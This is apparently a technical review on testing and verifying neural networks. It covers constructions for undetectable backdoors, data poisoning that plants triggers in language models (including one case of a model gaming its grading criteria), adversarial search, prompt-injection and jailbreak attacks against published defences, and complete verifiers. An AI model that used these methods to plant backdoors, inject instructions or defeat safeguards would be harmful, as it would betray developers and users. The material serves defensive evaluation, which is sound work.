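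*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate the effect from data, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans refined it in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They considered a classifier that mislabels 5% of CIFAR-10 images and an adversary that can change each input by up to 8 brightness steps. They estimated that if the errors are in the best possible place for robustness, the adversary can raise the error rate to only about 6.3%. The earlier method had estimated 18.1%.

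On this evidence, geometry does not force image classifiers to be as fragile as they are. However, Prescott and colleagues show only that a less fragile classifier exists, not that anyone could train it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also argues that estimates of this kind are unrealistic because they ignore the images' labels.

With real networks, the more likely problem is where the errors occur. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on an artificial visual task with nearly unlimited data. Errors on random test images were mostly hard cases near the true boundary between classes, whereas crafted errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attack could use only images that the task itself could produce, 90% of the crafted errors disappeared. Restricting what an adversary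 can submit may therefore help a great deal, if the restriction can be enforced. It would not have helped with Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, where all the errors were on legitimate inputs.

### Few inputs, and locks that do not click

Violations can also be hard to hit when there are only a few inputs. Suppose a component has five inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only inside a cube of side 0.1. The cube fills $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$ of the space, so 300,000 uniform draws have a 95% chance of hitting it. With twenty inputs, the cube fills $10^{-20}$ of the space. A 95% chance of hitting it then takes $3 \times 10^{20}$ draws, or about 9,500 years at a billion draws per second.

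An adversary may need far fewer tries than random testing to find a failure. Suppose a component has twenty inputs with ten settings each, and it fails only when all twenty are in the failing range. If its output shows when a single input has entered that range, the adversary can search the inputs one at a time, which takes at most 200 tries. Many attacks work in roughly this way, by following small changes in a network's scores. If the output shows nothing until all twenty inputs are right, the adversary has to guess too, unless someone has told them which settings cause the failure.

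### Violations that someone has planted

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can build such a backdoor into a classifier. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could secretly sell applicants a service that adjusts a few details of an application so that the model always approves it.

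Formally, an honest training algorithm would produce a classifier $h$. The dishonest firm runs a different algorithm, which produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, anyone can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ on which $\tilde h$ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test $A$ that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

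is negligible. Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. For *black-box* undetectability, the test can only run the classifier on inputs of its choice. For *white-box* undetectability, it can also read all the weights.

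A simple version of the construction uses a checksum. The firm sorts the inputs into, say, 2,048 groups and picks a secret bit for each. The backdoor opens only if each group's count of non-negative inputs is odd or even as its bit requires. A set of inputs chosen without knowing the bits opens it with probability $2^{-2048}$, which is less than $10^{-616}$. Someone who knows the bits needs to flip the sign of at most one input per group, plus one more to choose the answer. Getting only 2,047 groups right gives no sign that the backdoor is close to opening. However, the bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads the weights can copy them.

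A digital signature removes this weakness. In a signature scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The firm splits each input into ordinary content $w$, a bit $y$ that encodes the desired answer, and a part $s$ that can hold a signature:

$$\tilde h(w,y,s) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y) \\ h(w,y,s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

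The network contains only the public key, and the firm keeps the private one. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester who finds a difference has forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure can forge one. Secure schemes exist if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. So no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor, even if the tester chooses them cleverly.

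Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability only for much simpler networks. In the main case, the network has one hidden layer of cosine units, with random weights that training never changes. The firm draws these weights from a distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from a Gaussian, but with these weights, adding a secret vector to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. This reverses the sign of every unit and so flips the answer. The firm tampers only with the random numbers, so it can use the agreed training data and run the rest of the algorithm faithfully.

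*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers ordinary training methods, provided that the developer *obfuscates* the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same answers but is very hard to understand. A firm might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The proof requires a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation*: if two programs of equal size behave identically, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

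| Construction | Networks it covers | What the inspector may examine | Assumption | Can others copy the trick from examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random features | One hidden layer with random weights | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard (for cosine units) | Yes, from one input seen before and after the change |
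| Obfuscation | Any neural network, obfuscated after training | All weights of the obfuscated network | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the idea to language models. Text has no low-order digits to hide a signature in, so they assume a steganographic function, which can hide a message in normal-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

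None of these theorems shows that an ordinarily trained network contains violations of this kind. Each one assumes a dishonest developer, and nobody has a reason to think normal training produces a signature checker by accident. The white-box results do not cover a network whose layers were all trained normally and whose weights the client receives without obfuscation. With the signature construction, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the checking circuit but would not learn how to trigger the backdoor.

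Suppose an efficient, sound verifier can certify honestly trained networks against changes as large as those a white-box backdoor needs. It could not certify the backdoored network, so running it would distinguish the two and reveal the backdoor. A training method therefore cannot both produce networks that are efficiently certifiable against such changes and allow a white-box undetectable backdoor that needs them.

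The signature theorem shows that a learned component can pass any feasible number of tests and still have a violation close to every input. Running more tests therefore does not protect a client who cannot trust the developer.

### Backdoors that come from training data

An attacker who cannot modify the network directly may still be able to contribute training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can look harmless when tested separately but create a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

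In the main experiment, researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of the resulting lists, none of which contained a German word. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training time does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

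Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, and training attributes the German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, so the name becomes the better explanation. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model predicts that the trained copy will show a fraction

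$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

of the trait when the name appears. Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists blaming the task and the name. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%. The formula does not cover everything, since another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more of them.

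The effect extends beyond hidden signals in number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label "7". The network then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to. Mixing in clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but barely changed it under a normal prompt.

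A random sample of prompts can easily miss such a backdoor if few prompts mention Michael, just as it can miss failures that affect only customers who write in a rare dialect. But a tester might guess a name, unlike a signature, and prompts that only resembled the grading prompt also triggered some of the misaligned behaviour. The evidence comes from small models and poisoned data that the researchers built themselves, so the size of the effect in frontier model training is uncertain.

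### Changing the model instead of finding the backdoor

A defender can disable a backdoor without detecting it, for example by removing whatever distinguishes the poisoned examples from the rest of the data. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the number prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardizing templates and source tags before mixing data, but have not yet tested this as a defence. Diluting the mixture with unrelated data weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it.

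Retraining a suspect network may not remove a backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output. On inputs without a valid signature, small changes to the signature checker typically have no effect, so training leaves the checker unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to freeze a whole network by running three copies and outputting the majority answer. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which can't change the majority, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. A client would presumably notice that retraining had no effect. Whether the white-box backdoors can survive retraining is an open question.

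The client can also average the network's output over noisy copies of each input. For a network $h$ with outputs between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged version $\bar h$ satisfies

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \;\le\; \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

This holds even if an attacker designed $h$, so a backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than $\sigma$ stops working. Averaging reduces accuracy, however, because it also blurs real distinctions. The proof that the result stays accurate assumes that the true answers vary slowly from input to input, but the client can measure accuracy on a sample instead. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can still design the backdoor around larger changes.

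Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, go further and show that a defender can sometimes provably weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor using queries alone. They draw on *random self-reducibility*, a property of problems in which the answer for any one input follows from the answers for random inputs. A textbook example is the parity of a fixed but unknown set of bits, for which

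$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

for every string $r$, where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying. Suppose that a model of this function fails on 1% of uniformly random inputs, and that an adversary picks $x$. The defender draws a random $r$, queries the model on $r$ and on $x \oplus r$, and combines the answers. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so the adversary cannot steer either one into the backdoor, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over eleven repetitions is wrong less than once in ten million.

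In this case a low failure rate, which a random sample can establish, does protect against an adversary, because the true answers for parity are related in a known way. Nobody knows of a comparable relation that would recover the label of one photograph from the labels of random ones.

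## Attack search: what a successful or failed attack shows

Testers who worry about an adversary usually search for violations instead of drawing inputs at random. If the search finds one, it permanently refutes the worst-case claim for that network and input region. If the search finds nothing, it leaves open whether any input it did not try violates the claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

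Retraining the network on the violation produces a different network, for which nobody has tested the claim yet, and the claim is still refuted for the original.

### Bounds from above and below

Researchers often run attacks and proofs on the same fixed set of test images, with a perturbation ball around each. The network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly throughout the ball. An attack can only show that an image does not belong in that share, and a proof can only show that it does. Therefore

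$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose a verifier certifies 450 of 1,000 images and an attack fails on 600. The robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided. A better attack can lower the 60%, and a better verifier can raise the 45%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both figures for its networks, and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the attack result as an upper bound on how many images any verifier could certify. If an attack succeeds on a certified image, the verifier has a bug or a rounding problem.

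### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is *projected gradient descent*, the PGD of earlier sections. It needs a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network does badly on input $x$ with true label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

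$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

where $B$ is the perturbation ball. For a ball that allows each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which stay fixed here.) Its sign shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel raises the loss.
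3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$, say 2 brightness steps, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball, which is what $\Pi_B$ does. If a pixel was 100 in the original image and the step took it to 110, set it to 108.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps or until the label changes, then restart from another random point.

Bollig's two-input network, which returns roughly the larger input, shows why the restarts matter. In this example, the loss is the overshoot (the output minus the larger input), the region is the square where both inputs are between 0 and 10, and the step size is 0.5. A search from (5, 3) lowers both inputs and reaches (2, 0) after six steps. The output there is 2.227, so the overshoot is 0.227, which violates the permitted error of 0.1. The search then follows the edge to (10, 0), the worst point in the square. A search from (3, 5) also lowers both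 inputs, but it ends at (0, 0) with an overshoot of only 0.07, because each further step leaves the square and the projection returns it to that corner.

Nearly half of all starting points lead the search to a violation, although violations fill only 3.8% of the square. This is why a search usually beats random sampling. But more than half of the starting points lead to no violation, so a single failed run is weak evidence that none exist.

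Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. By the zero-failure bound, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to an outlier, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the search they ran, so it doesn't cover violations that the search cannot reach, and Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated worse points may exist. They conjecture, more narrowly, that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

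### How image defences fell

A search can also fail because the gradient is useless, even when violations are common. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it made the attack much more successful on one published CIFAR-10 network, which had looked robust largely because of the scale of its scores.

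Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making gradients unusable. Some included a step with no meaningful slope, and others randomized the input. The researchers replaced the blocked step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or averaged over the randomness. Six of the seven then failed completely and one failed in part. The other two defences used *adversarial training*, which trains the network on violations that an attack finds during training. One of these, Mądry and colleagues' network, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with their original results.

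By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had undergone such a test, without needing new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

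Croce and Hein nevertheless built an automatic test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, it or a version that needs slightly more computation found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower. They offer it as a minimum test. The choice of search still makes a large difference. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for one training method under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

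Athalye and colleagues suggest several ways to check that an attack search is working. If the attack may change the image without limit, it should always succeed, and enlarging the ball of allowed changes should raise its success rate. Random sampling should not find violations that the gradient search misses. A failure to find violations is much more informative when the search passes these checks, but even then a gradient search can miss counterexamples that a complete solver finds.

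### Searching through text

The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. An attacker on a language model can only swap one token for another, and each swap is such a large jump that the gradient predicts its effect poorly. Small changes of wording can also shift a model's behaviour abruptly.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that the gradient helped little in searching for prompt injections. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, token swaps chosen with the gradient succeeded about 25% of the time and random swaps about 33%. In their main comparison, gradient-guided attacks had a success rate of 24.1%, while a search in which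 another language model wrote and revised the text had a success rate of 45.2% and used far less computing time.

Attackers of language models therefore rely mainly on three other methods. In search, a language model proposes variations on earlier attempts, and a scoring program keeps the most promising ones. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make successful attacks more likely. The third method is to ask people to find attacks, which they are still good at.

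### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried all of these, including gradients, on 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection and others target *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to obtain content that the model should refuse. The defences work by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs with a second model, or using a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most promising for each defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

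Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents, fixed attacks against them succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Those figures depend on the model behind the defence. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

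| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (a hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence. Anyone who tested a new defence on that model with that attack would have measured the same 0% and might have credited the defence.

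The success rate on a fixed prompt set measures how a system handles a sample of old attacks, which people and programs produced against earlier systems. If none succeeds, the result at most bounds the failure rate on further prompts from the same source. A new attacker has no reason to draw from that source, and can avoid it simply by discarding attacks that fail. Developers may also have trained on the published prompts. Old attacks are still worth replaying because doing so takes little effort and any success is a real violation.

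Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because together they made many independent attempts, while the search had one run per scenario. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search.

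In the MELON challenge, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. But participants could keep submitting, and together they produced 69 successful injections, so the success rate alone would make MELON look stronger than it was.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Later work confirms that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, including PIGuard and MELON. With the strongest attack of each kind, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

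Frontier models have become much harder to attack. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacking model of the same name, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than human testers had in a public contest in late 2025. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted every human attack replayed from that contest. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks on GPT-5.6, under 4% of its attempts succeeded. However, GPT-5.6 had trained against this same attacker, and Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

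In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how well a model resists attack as the attacker improves. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked in teams and shared notes, trying to make a target model take an action its user had not requested. The target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted three weaker Gemini attackers in all 100 scenarios, with 150 queries allowed per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, the target resisted in 87 scenarios, and in only 66 when the limit rose to 320 queries. These are not rates of real-world harm, because the requested actions were mostly harmless and the researchers had switched off the defences that surround the model in Google's products. The results do show that a model can resist several attackers every time and still fail against a stronger one.

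The defences that have resisted attack longest tend to be outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to try to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against explicit rules. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to beat it did no better, at 2.6%. They used one small model and one handwritten attack, and call the result a single small-scale data point.

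Nasr and colleagues did not attack designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, such an attack could not have succeeded because the text could not change the plan. This worst-case argument relies on the system's structure and does not require a record of failed attacks. It applies only to tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which excludes much useful work.

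### What a failed search can support

A failed search shows that a particular attacker, with particular resources, did not find a violation. In Kurakin and colleagues' strongest test, sixteen agents running Gemini 4 Argon, with no access to the target's private reasoning and up to 320 queries per scenario, failed in 66 of 100 scenarios. With these details, readers can judge whether the attackers they expect are weaker or stronger, which they could not do from "66% robust" alone.

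The details matter because changing any of them can change the result:

- *Access.* The report should state whether the attacker could see the weights, the scores, the model's reasoning or only its final answers, and whether the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on one model, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of the defence and in 95% with it.
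- *Skill.* Hofer and colleagues tried to find injections that work across many tasks. Success against Qwen3-4B was 10.7% when GPT-5 Mini wrote the attacks and 45.2% when GPT-5 did. For human testers, the equivalent is their experience and the hours they spent.
- *Compute and attempts.* In the same study, the average attack of this kind on GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, but 30% of the tasks fell at least once over four optimization runs and repeated trials.

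A tester cannot calculate an attacker's success rate over a hundred attempts from the rate for one. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, evidently because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

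Statistics can still help if the attacker stays fixed. If the 100 scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, the Clopper-Pearson interval for 34 successes would put that attacker's success rate on the whole set between 25% and 44%. For the weaker attackers, with no successes in 100, the upper limit is 3%. Both results can be true because they concern different attackers. The zero-failure bound does not, however, justify claiming a failure rate below 0.02% from the 15,000 attacks on the output filter. Those attacks were not independent draws, since each built on earlier ones, and the next attacker may try something else.

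*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) words its conclusion carefully. On one model and one kind of jailbreak, two adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 6% to at most 24%, compared with 78% without the defence. The paper treats this as evidence that the mechanism is "not trivially bypassed", but not as evidence of robustness.

### The comparison with cryptography

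Failed attacks are not proof, but much of cryptography depends on them. People trust the one-way functions behind digital signatures largely because skilled attackers have tried and failed to invert them. Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows the design, as in an adaptive attack. Mądry and colleagues compare restricting their adversary to gradients with the limit cryptographers place on an adversary's computing time.

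A limit on computing time applies to every attacker, but an attacker can avoid a limit to gradients by using a method that doesn't need them, as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack does.

Evidence from failed attacks also accumulates more easily in cryptography than in machine learning. Many cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of a few shared problems, often with a proof that anyone who breaks the system could solve the problem. A failed attempt to solve one of these problems is evidence for the security of every system that relies on it, and this evidence can accumulate for decades. A failed attack on a neural network is mainly evidence about that network, which its developer may replace within months.

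Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can make guessing require far more computation than any realistic attacker has. No known setting in a language model has the same effect. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, increasing the number of queries from 150 to 320 raised the attacker's success rate from 13% to 34%. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may legitimately rely on the computation needed to break it, but they would not count one that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours.

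## Complete solvers: proving that no violation exists

A complete solver analyzes whole sets of inputs, rather than trying them one at a time as an attack does. Most solvers target networks of *ReLU* units, like the bracketed terms in Bollig's two-input network. When a unit's weighted total is positive, the unit is *active* and outputs that total. Otherwise it is *inactive* and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function whose maximum over a box is easy to find, but there can be too many combinations of active and inactive units to check one by one.

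### A network with two units

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is at most 2.5.

*Interval bounds* require the least computation. Each total lies between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because the calculation does not account for both units depending on the same inputs. The first unit outputs 2 only at (1, 1), where the second outputs 0.

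A *linear relaxation* keeps track of that dependence. It replaces each unit with a straight line that never lies below the unit's true output. For a total $z$ between −2 and 2, the line is $z/2 + 1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The improvement comes from cancelling the two $x_2$ terms. But 3 is still above 2.5, so a method that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

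Splitting on which units are active removes the remaining error:

| First unit | Second unit | $y$ equals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | active | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

No input gives more than 2, so the property holds.

### Branch and bound

A solver can often skip some of these cases. Suppose it starts by splitting on only the first unit. Where that unit is inactive, it contributes nothing, and the line for the second unit gives $y \le (x_1-x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$, so this branch needs no further split. Where the first unit is active, the same calculation gives a bound of 3, so the solver splits that branch on the second unit and gets a bound of 2 in both halves, completing the proof with three cases instead of four.

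This procedure, called *branch and bound*, computes a bound, stops if the bound settles the question, and otherwise splits and repeats. A network with 300 units has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive units, and closing a branch early can eliminate a huge share of them. Bounds also show that many units are always active or always inactive within a small region, so those units never need a split.

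Solvers can split the input region instead. Cutting the square at $x_1 = 0$ gives relaxed bounds of 1.33 on the left and 2.67 on the right, and cutting the right half again at 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4. That also proves the property with three cases. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image once would produce more than $10^{900}$ boxes.

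Cutting the square into smaller boxes also requires that the property hold with some margin. The property $y \le 2$ is true as well, and splitting on the units proves it with the same three cases. Smaller boxes never prove it, because the relaxed bound on any box containing the corner (1, 1) stays slightly above 2.

### Handing the problem to a general solver

Engineers can also write the question in a form that existing optimization software accepts. In *mixed-integer linear programming*, some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. For a unit with total $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $a$, the encoding adds a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1:

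$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

With $\delta = 1$ these constraints force $a = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $a = 0$. If $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, they allow any $a$ between the unit's true output and the straight line of the relaxation. The software therefore starts with a bound of 3 again for the two-unit network, then branches on the $\delta$s.

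*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. The encoding requires each unit to satisfy either $z \ge 0$ and $a = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $a = 0$. The solver then looks for an input that violates the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the verifier NeuralSAT records every combination of unit states it finds to be impossible, so it can skip all later cases containing that combination.

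### NP-hardness, and what it rules out

In the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". One unit can check that clause, because

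$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3\big)$$

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses, so that $y_1$ reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To stop the solver from cheating with fractions, let $y_2$ be the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$ over all variables, which is zero only if every $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A fast complete verifier would solve every such puzzle fast.

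So every known complete verifier needs a time limit, and some questions will exceed it. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases and implies little about typical ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 puzzles of much the same form, with up to 100 variables and a time limit averaging about 100 seconds. Four tools solved all of them.

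### From Reluplex to the present

Reluplex adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to ReLU units. It was tested on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system on which ε-ProVe later ran its sampled check. ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks. Each has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 units, and five outputs, one for each possible turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output. Reluplex's original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

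These networks are now an easy benchmark. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving that no violation exists in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

Faster computers are part of the reason, but the methods have changed too. α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, relies on a fast method for computing linear bounds. The method starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unit with a line, until it has a single linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. For the two-unit network, that function is $x_1 + 2$.

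The α refers to a choice of lines. When a unit's output enters with a minus sign, an upper bound needs a line below the unit. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. For example, the expression $(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is never positive. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an upper bound of 2, while $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact maximum, 0. The solver adjusts thousands of these slopes by gradient descent and can stop at any point, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound.

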